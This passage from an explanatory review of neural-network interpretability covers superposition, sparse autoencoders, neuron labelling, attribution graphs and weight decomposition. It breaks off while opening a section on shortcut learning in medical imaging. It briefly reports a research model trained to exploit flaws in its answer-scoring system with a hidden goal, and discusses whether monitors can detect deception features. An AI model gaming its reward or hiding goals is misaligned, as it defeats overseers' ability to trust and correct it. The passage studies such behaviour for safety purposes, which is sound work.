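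*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two other premises. The theorem still holds for agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below ½. At ½ or above, an agent could flip a coin between the two options of every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. The theorem also holds for agents that can't fully observe the state, with the strange result that an agent must know how its environment works even if every state looks the same to it.

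This is possible because the bets have no deadline, so after choosing its first action, the agent can move at random until it has made all its attempts. It needs to know the odds but never where it is. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result no longer holds if the goals refer to what the agent observes, and that it may not hold if the agent is penalized for taking too long. Most practical goals involve observations or a penalty for delay.

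Even a perfect table of transition probabilities doesn't show how variables that change in the same step affect each other. If a pump and a valve can both change in one step, the table gives the probability of each combination after each action, but not whether the pump affects the valve or the valve affects the pump. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can reach every goal without knowing this, as long as the environment stays the same. But if the valve jams, the agent needs to know whether the pump depends on it. Richens and Everitt (2024) had already proved that an agent that can adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

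## Directions, features, curves and neurons as units of meaning

A proof that a network must contain a world model doesn't show which parts of its activations make up that model. To interpret the activations, researchers have to divide them into parts that each mean something, and they disagree about what those parts are. Many look for directions in latent space, often using a learned dictionary, while others study curves or individual neurons. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, such as the language of a text or the position of a car.

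### Directions that overlap

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in latent space, and the distance along that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. An activation vector is then a weighted sum of directions:

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here dᵢ is the direction of a feature and fᵢ is its strength. *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (Lee, 2024) gives a well-known example, in which subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy produces a vector for Rome. The edits to Othello-GPT are stronger evidence, because adding the directions for "mine" and "yours" changed the predicted moves as the rules required.

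If all the directions had to be at right angles to each other, a layer with 1,000 units could represent only 1,000 features, and a language model presumably needs many more. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more features than this by using directions that aren't all at right angles.

Suppose a layer has two units and has to represent three features of a text: whether it is in Basque, whether it is about chess and whether it mentions DNA. The network can space the three directions evenly around a circle:

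- Basque: (1, 0)
- Chess: (−0.5, 0.87)
- DNA: (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer can measure each feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. A Basque recipe produces the vector (1, 0), which gives 1 for Basque and −0.5 for the other two features. If the later layer replaces negative numbers with zero, all three measurements are correct. A Basque article about chess produces (0.5, 0.87), the sum of two directions, which gives 0.5 for Basque, 0.5 for chess and −1 for the third feature. Basque and chess both appear at half their real strength, an error called interference. A text with all three features produces (0, 0), the same vector as a text with none of them.

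The arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each of three features occurs independently in 1% of texts, two or more occur together in only about 0.03% of texts, compared with half of texts if each feature occurs in 50%. More dimensions also help. Two random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically have a dot product of only about 0.03, so the layer can hold far more than 1,000 features, although small errors add up when many are active. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes the same trade-off for five concepts in two units, where a network might mistake "dog" and "heart" together for "apple".

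Many single units respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Superposition is one possible cause, but the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating the two. For example, a layer with two units can be polysemantic without superposition if it has just two features, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, but the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

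### Dictionaries of features

If features overlap, researchers need some way to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions without any labels. It receives an activation vector h, computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary, and tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimises the average of

‖h − (f₁d₁ + … + fₘdₘ)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + fₘ)

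over a large number of activation vectors. The strengths can't be negative, and each direction has a length of 1. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most of the strengths to zero, and the researcher chooses λ to balance the two terms. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the layer has units. Afterwards, a person or a language model looks at the texts in which each direction is most active and writes a label for it.

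The formula favors short descriptions, which may not match the features that the network uses. In the example with three features, the dictionary can rebuild the vector for a Basque chess article, (0.5, 0.87), as 1 × Basque + 1 × chess, with a penalty of 2λ. But that vector also has a length of 1, so a dictionary with a separate entry for "Basque chess" can rebuild it with a penalty of only λ. If enough of the training texts are about Basque chess, training favors learning that entry, even if the network represents the language and the topic as separate features.

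Early results were encouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many understandable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features for immunology, coding errors and deception. As Lee describes, the company also released a version of the model for 24 hours with the Golden Gate Bridge feature added to its representation of every word. This version brought up the bridge whatever anyone asked, so the feature clearly influenced the output.

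Dictionaries fared less well when compared with simpler tools. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than classifiers built from dictionary features, and it made sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on more than a hundred classification tasks that year and found no consistent advantage for dictionaries, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts, as *Methodological disaster zone* notes.

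Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* also reports that different teams got different results when they made dictionaries for the same model. It adds that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might turn out to respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion.

Sparse autoencoders can also find features with plausible labels in transformers whose weights are random. This may be because text already combines many rare properties, which random layers largely preserve. Some features of trained networks clearly come from training, but the usual average scores can't identify them. Sparse autoencoders therefore need an untrained baseline as much as probes do.

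The comparison with probes somewhat undervalues dictionaries, which can reveal features that nobody was looking for. A probe needs labelled examples of something a researcher has already thought of. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find additional curve detectors in the early layers of an image classifier that researchers had studied closely for years. These filled gaps in the set of curve detectors already known. The result supports using dictionaries as a source of ideas, but not treating one as a complete list of what a network represents.

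### Points along a curve

Some quantities don't fit on a straight line. Months repeat, so December should be as close to January as January is to February. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an article by the interpretability company Goodfire, lists dozens of studies that found curved arrangements in activations. In language models, these include loops for the days of the week and the months of the year. Gurnee and colleagues found another in a Claude model in 2025, a smooth curve for the number of characters so far in a line of text. Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text requires this number.

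In the simplest version of the loop, month number k lies at the point (cos 30k°, sin 30k°). Moving forward three months is a quarter turn from any starting month. The straight line from January to July passes through the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every month. An edit that stops halfway along this line gives the later layers a vector that no month would produce. An edit that stops halfway from January to July along the circle would reach April or October, depending on the direction.

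Goodfire tested this kind of edit on a network trained on "mountain car", a simple simulation of a car in a valley. The network received the car's current state and a random action (accelerate left or right) and learned to predict the next picture. The activation vectors for different car positions formed a bent line, with neighbouring positions next to each other. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to these vectors. When they moved the activations along the curve, the car in the predicted picture moved smoothly up and down the hill.

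When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line between two positions, the picture became garbled on the way. Some of these lines crossed another part of the string, and the car jumped to the position represented there. The jumps are especially good evidence that the network uses the string to represent position, since general damage to the activations would not put the car in that particular place. But finding an unknown curve in a language model is much harder, because this network was small and the researchers knew in advance which quantity to look for.

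A linear probe can still work on a curved representation. In the months example, the sine and cosine are both linear functions of the activations, and position along a gentle arc is almost one too. Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes could therefore predict dates well, even though Goodfire lists years among the quantities that language models represent as curves. The exact shape matters more for editing the activations than for probing them.

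It also matters to someone who wants to understand them, because sparse autoencoders tend to cut curves into pieces. Goodfire found a curve in a language model for words that rhyme with "-ore", exactly or loosely. "Door" is near one end, "car" is further along, and "wire" is near the other end. The dictionary used 23 features to rebuild this curve. These are some of the labels that an automatic system gave them:

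- Words beginning with "Hor"
- Statistical correlation
- Absorption and absorbance
- The word "Corporate" in titles and names of organisations
- Legal parties such as "Petitioner" and "Plaintiff"
- Closing tags in XML and HTML
- Triangle sides and right triangles

Of the 23 labels, 17 describe words or fragments that contain "or", so they are less random than they look. But none mentions rhyme, and a reader of the list would probably conclude that the model was tracking spelling. This is partly because the labelling system described each feature separately. Goodfire also states that researchers can reconstruct curves from dictionary features. However, a list of labels for separate positions on a hill doesn't show which positions are next to each other, and that information is essential to a world model.

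### The cat, the car and the V shape

Researchers can find single neurons without using a second model. The sentiment neuron was an early success, but many researchers gave up on interpreting neurons one by one, partly because of a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the usual interpretation at the time, which was that two unrelated features happened to share a neuron.

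In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had made that unit famous, withdrew this interpretation. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. The cat-and-car unit detects a V shape, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, it also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a later revision to the essay clarifies that the unit still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape.

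Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. Almost no units in the original network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but in the new version 99% to 100% were. He then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. The small ones had a single unit for many kinds of car, while the large ones had separate units for specific kinds. This fits poorly with the superposition hypothesis, which predicts that a network short of units will combine cars with something unrelated. However, these findings depend on Cammarata's judgement of which units are easy to interpret. Sparse autoencoders also found extra curve detectors in the original network, which shows that examining units one by one can miss features.

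Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron acquires related meanings as it develops. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy" and eventually "do it yourself", even though that phrase doesn't contain "iy".

### Ninety per cent of what

In language models, "neuron" usually means a hidden unit in an MLP. In many recent models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

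He also returned to GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons. The Hindustan Times reports that in a random sample of 500, he found that about 70% had just one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the same model.

With a sample of 500, chance would typically shift the 70% by no more than about four percentage points either way, but a different definition of "one meaning" could shift it much further. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the increase from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. The figures come from different models, and the researchers used different tools and criteria. The comparison within GPT-2 XL uses a single model, but the tools and criteria still differ.

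Cammarata concedes that his percentages depend on how he classifies activations, especially weak ones. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

Better tools can therefore reveal a real connection. In another case that thezvi quotes from the essay, a neuron responded to "pr", encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both. The guess that "pr" connected them was specific and could easily have been wrong. The chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is less convincing, because a researcher can connect almost any two meanings with enough intermediate steps.

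Neel Nanda, who used linear probes to find the board in Othello-GPT and leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a similar objection. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. IBTimes UK quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that nobody can guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might help form a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

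### Labels that make predictions

One way to test a label is to use it to predict what the neuron will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, did this for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many MLPs, which are called experts. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

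- A language model used a description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's activation for each token. The predictions made up for 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that this method could restore. This result covers only strong activations.
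- A language model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third result is the most impressive because it goes beyond the examples in the collection. The 95% in the first result is less impressive than it looks, because random text is an easy test. A neuron for Colorado would be easy to predict on text that rarely mentions anything similar, but harder to predict on a passage about Utah. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single function or one that far outweighs the rest, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Their Colorado neuron also has a rare function connected with tornadoes.

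*NeuronScope* (2026) allows for a neuron to have several meanings by sorting the text that activates it into groups and explaining each group separately. For instance, one neuron might respond both to descriptions of causes and to certain uses of prepositions.

A neuron may be easier to understand from its effect on the output than from the inputs that activate it. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream, so every neuron has its own direction. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama 3.1 model that adds "John" to the answers to two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

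In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time only about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. The study also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent concepts related to the fact.

### How many neurons one prediction needs

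Even perfect neuron labels would be of limited use if every prediction depended on all the neurons. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts for each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with dictionary features, which weakens one of the main arguments for training a dictionary.

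A pseudonymous researcher or group then tested whether the result holds for other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in error to the same 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

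| Family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The original figure also left out the "shared expert", an MLP that processes every token, because Tigges and colleagues did not switch off any of its neurons. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept in the model rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer lowered that share to 12%. These corrections don't overturn the finding that a minority of neurons accounts for most of the model's performance, but nobody could read 286,000 labels for every token, even if each label were correct.

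Cammarata expects the work to get easier, because each neuron researchers understand limits the possible explanations of the neurons connected to it. As thezvi quotes him, he considers it "highly speculative" that this might be most of what interpretability needs. Some representations may be hard to put into words. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues described a subspace of representations that a language model can verbalise. Methods that rely on verbal labels could miss representations outside that subspace.

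Labels for neurons could also hide a curve, as the dictionary's labels hid the rhyme. A network might track the position of the car in the valley with twenty neurons, each active on one short stretch of the hill. Every neuron would then have an accurate label, but a researcher would still have to work out how the network combines their activity with the speed and the chosen action to predict the car's next position.

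## What an explanation of activations can establish

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. But when they traced the calculation, they found the steps described earlier, in which one part of the model estimates the rough size of the sum and another works out the last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, which is a separate process from learning to add.

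The model's account is plausible because it makes sense to anyone who knows arithmetic, but it is unfaithful because it doesn't match how the model computed the answer. Even a faithful explanation is incomplete if it leaves out steps that affect the output, and it isn't unique if a different explanation passes all the same tests. A reader can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but checking the other properties requires experiments on the network.

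### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method behind the addition result. It produces a diagram called an attribution graph, which traces how a model arrived at one token of its output:

1. The researchers train a substitute for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features and keeps most of them at zero. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.
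2. They run a prompt through the original model and record how much each token draws on each earlier token. They keep these attention patterns fixed from then on.
3. They run the substitute on the same prompt. Wherever its output differs from the original's, they add the difference back as an "error node", which nobody can interpret.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
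5. They remove the nodes and connections that have little influence, label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions to a feature's input add up. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 connects to a "say Austin" feature with a weight of 0.5, and a "capital" feature with an activation of 3 connects to it with a weight of 0.6. An error node adds 0.7. The total input to "say Austin" is 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.6 + 0.7 = 4.5. The two features contribute 3.8 of this, or 84%.

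After step 3, the corrected substitute gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this, so it is no evidence that the two work in the same way or would match on other prompts. Without the corrections, the largest substitute, which had 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original 18-layer research model in 50% of cases. The researchers tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher.

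The labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues first concluded from examples of text that one feature represented sums ending in 5. They then checked it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and found that it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Researchers can't check a feature that responds to harmful requests, for example, in this way, because no one can list all the relevant inputs.

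Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the method for open models. Neuronpedia has since published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known attribution graph traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for rhymes with "it" led to features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. The "rabbit" features contributed to the last word of the line and also to "like", which leads up to it.

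Because the graph describes the substitute model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by editing the original model. Time reports that when they suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they suppressed the rhyme feature, it ended in "jaguar". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended with the added word 70% of the time. In one poem, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot poem, this kind of edit had an effect only at the line break.

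This is strong evidence that the model represented a word several tokens in advance and that the representation shaped the rest of the line. It is weaker evidence about poems in general, because the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or the substitute lacks features for some of the planned words.

Results from other models are mixed. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, with a stronger signal in larger models. But swapping activations between prompts showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on this information. *What's the plan?* reports that steering changed the rhyme in many models. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because strong steering can make a model respond to information it would normally ignore.

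*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard. A model plans only if one representation causes both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it, such as "an" before "accountant". By this standard, models often choose a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

### The missing part of the graph

Attribution graphs leave out a lot, even for the roughly one-quarter of prompts where Lindsey and colleagues find them satisfying. The largest substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised error of 21.7% in its outputs, although it used an average of 235 features per token. The substitute for the smaller research model had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features per token.

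Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features or the prompt, with more weight given to important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because error nodes can contribute at every step of a path. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at each step, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence along a two-step path is free of error nodes.

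Removing nodes from a graph makes it easier to read but less complete. When the researchers cut another graph from 236 nodes to 55, its completeness fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and at 27 nodes it was 0.58. Time quotes Anthropic as saying that people still need a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words.

An explanation of activations sometimes misses the part that matters. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which represent activity the explanation doesn't account for, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

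Neither score measures the parts of the computation that the method treats as given, including attention, so a graph could score perfectly and still omit the step a reader most wants to understand. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model found that word by searching for what had followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when the model chose the right year for the end of the Second World War from three options, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the question but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

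### Depth and accumulating errors

Later layers are generally harder to explain because each builds on the ones before, but some of their features are easy. Ameisen and colleagues found that the easiest features to label were those for particular words in the prompt, common in early layers, and those that promote particular words in the output, common in late layers. The features in between are more abstract, and explaining one properly means explaining everything that feeds into it.

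A substitute can shorten these chains, but the result may be less faithful to the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate dictionary for each layer produced a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. Its graph was easier to read, but it left out how features for Copenhagen and Denmark kept strengthening each other, which the other graph showed. If these features also strengthen each other in the original model, the simpler graph is inaccurate.

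Attention adds to the difficulty by moving information between tokens. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) studied this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, using a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547, which requires moving information about the opening bracket to the position of v. Removing the relevant attention output at v lowered the probability to 0.015 in the second layer and to 0.02 in the third. In the fourth layer, removing all but one part of the attention output lowered it only to 0.498. The third layer also located the bracket partly by using information the second layer had moved, so neither layer can be fully explained without the other.

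Errors in a substitute also grow with depth. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same edits in the substitute and the original, the resulting changes in the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The differences grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. Larger dictionaries reproduced the activations better but did worse on this test, so a substitute that reproduces activations more closely is not necessarily more faithful to the computation. Arora and colleagues avoid this source of error by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons.

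Finally, a network may have been using a part even if removing it changes nothing, because other parts can compensate for the loss. Othello-GPT did something similar when its sixth layer restored a disc that researchers had changed after the fifth. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads from several families of language models and found that later parts made up for some of the loss. This compensation varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the removed head's original effect.

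A model can also reach the same answer by several routes. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku used features for Texas as an intermediate step, but the attribution graph also showed direct connections from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Changing the intermediate step was therefore enough to change the answer in this case, but an explanation that mentions only that step would omit the direct route.

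### Several explanations of one network

A small invented network shows how two explanations can fit equally well. It receives two numbers, A and B, each 0 or 1, and has to say whether exactly one of them is 1. It has four hidden units:

- h₁ = max(0, A − B)
- h₂ = max(0, B − A)
- h₃ = A + B
- h₄ = max(0, A + B − 1)

The output is ½(h₁ + h₂) + ½(h₃ − 2h₄), and the answer is "yes" if the output is above 0.25. If A = 1 and B = 0, the units h₁ to h₄ are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the output is 1. If both inputs are 1, the units are 0, 0, 2 and 1, and the output is 0.

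A researcher switches off h₃ and h₄ and finds that the network still answers every question correctly, since the output is now 0.5 whenever it should be "yes". She concludes that the network checks for "A without B, or B without A". Her colleague switches off h₁ and h₂ instead, finds that the answers are still all correct, and concludes that the network checks for "at least one, but not both". Each has found a circuit that is enough to reproduce the behaviour, but the network uses both circuits.

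In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found this problem in trained networks, using networks and logical tasks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The result from Sutter and colleagues described earlier is more extreme, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can match an algorithm even to a language model with random weights.

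Restricting the mapping to simple functions and running the same procedure on an untrained network for comparison both help here, as they do with probes. Researchers can also require an explanation to predict the effects of edits on new kinds of input. This helps more with large tasks than with small ones, because a network with two binary inputs has only four possible input combinations, which leaves no new ones to test the explanation on.

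None of this guarantees a single explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether one is necessary. An explanation that correctly predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it may be good enough for many purposes. But if a hidden unit in the invented network fails, the two researchers will make different predictions, and an engineer would need to know about both circuits.

### Successful edits and false explanations

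An edit can produce the expected output for the wrong reason and so falsely appear to show where a network stores information. This happened in the example described earlier from Makelov and colleagues' *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), where the edit activated a normally idle hidden unit.

Wu and colleagues replied that the test for such illusions would also reject some explanations that most researchers would accept. They attributed the illusions in the 2023 experiments to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the edits. The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. A direction that reliably changes the output is useful for controlling a model, even if it doesn't show where the model normally stores the information.

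Edits based on attribution graphs also need care, because some of their effects are guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues hold the edited activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so this is true of the direct effects before that layer. They treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

Even experiments that suppress features can mislead, because an explanation that fits one result may fail on another. When researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6" while a model added 36 and 59, it answered 98. The final 8 could mean that the model had replaced the missing 6 with a second 9, since 9 + 9 = 18. But that explanation predicts an answer of 92 when the "ends in 9" features are suppressed, and the model answered 91.

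### Decomposing the weights

Activations are the results of a computation. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* of the study by Braun and colleagues points out that reading activations doesn't immediately explain the computation. The weights carry out the computation and stay the same for every input, so Braun and colleagues tried to divide them into meaningful parts instead.

Their method writes each table of weights, W, as a sum of simple pieces:

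W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece measures how much of its input lies along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another direction, u. A remainder, Δ, makes the pieces add up exactly to the original weights, so the method doesn't need a substitute with a different design. A second network estimates which pieces matter for each token. The pieces are trained to be simple, with only a few needed at a time.

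Testing whether pieces matter by removing them all together can miss important ones. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the score for "his" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both would seem unimportant, but removing just one would change the prediction. Braun and colleagues therefore require that the unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the prediction. They can't try every combination, so they search for the most damaging ones.

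In the small language model, this produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. The researchers then looked for the pieces behind a single prediction, "her" after "The princess lost". They kept two sets of pieces and measured the probability of "her" first with all the others removed, then with whichever of the others the search chose to switch back on:

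| Pieces kept | All others removed | Most damaging combination found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

In the six-piece explanation, one route carries the information that a princess is female and another uses "lost" to predict a pronoun. The six pieces also predict "her" if "princess" is replaced by "lady". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the complete model's 0.586, so the explanation must have left something out. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words.

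Braun and colleagues believe the same problem affects much of the earlier research that identified circuits by switching off everything else. In the bracket example, removing the second layer's attention output from the complete model almost eliminated the correct prediction. When it was removed from the circuit, with all the other pieces switched off, the probability of the correct prediction stayed at about 1. A small circuit can therefore reproduce a behaviour while giving a false impression of which parts the complete model needs.

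Braun and colleagues' decomposition is also far from complete. Using only the pieces marked as important, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. A longer search also finds combinations of pieces that destroy the model's predictions. They don't know how demanding the search should be, because a powerful enough search can exploit random interference between unused pieces and make a good explanation fail. Wu and colleagues' objection to the test for illusions raises much the same problem.

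The researchers also tried to use their understanding to edit the model. They changed one part of the model to make it turn every emoticon into a surprised face, and the edit mostly worked. But ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, so in this case the explanation was not yet more useful than the standard method.

Another approach is to train models whose weights are easier to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied a transformer in which most weights are zero. They found that only 12% to 31% of its weights had a single short description of what they were for.

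### Showing that nothing is missing

One good experiment can show that a network represents a concept. But to show that the network contains nothing else that matters, researchers would have to account for all of its relevant parts, including those their tools can't detect.

Some of those parts matter because they are inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and features for familiar people turn them off. An attribution graph normally includes only active features, so it wouldn't show this step. Ameisen and colleagues found it by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. They had to suspect that familiarity mattered before making that comparison.

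A concept can also be spread over many features. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Someone who monitored a single "during" feature would miss some cases, and the same could happen with a feature for deception or a dangerous drug interaction.

How much reassurance a failed search provides depends on how often the search would succeed if there were something to find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a method would detect it a quarter of the time. If the method finds nothing, the probability is

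(0.1 × 0.75) / (0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.077

so the risk has fallen only from 10% to about 7.7%. If the method would detect the mechanism 95% of the time, the risk would fall to about 0.6%. Lindsey and colleagues accept that finding no problems with their present methods would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

Nobody knows the detection rate for problems that researchers haven't thought of. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Features related to those flaws were active in every conversation with the assistant, even when they were irrelevant to the question. But the researchers already knew about the model's hidden goal, which made the features much easier to recognise.

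## Trust in medical systems

A network that reads X-rays can score well on a test without representing the disease, by relying on something else in the images that tends to accompany it. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Most of the studies below report an AUC (or AUROC), the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

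### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new patients from the same two institutions and 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's. About 91% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the other images came from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone predicted pneumonia with an AUC of 0.861. A network could also be trained to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of images from these two hospitals.

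To find out whether pneumonia networks exploit this, the researchers assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Pneumonia affected 5% of every group, and only its division between the hospitals varied:

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
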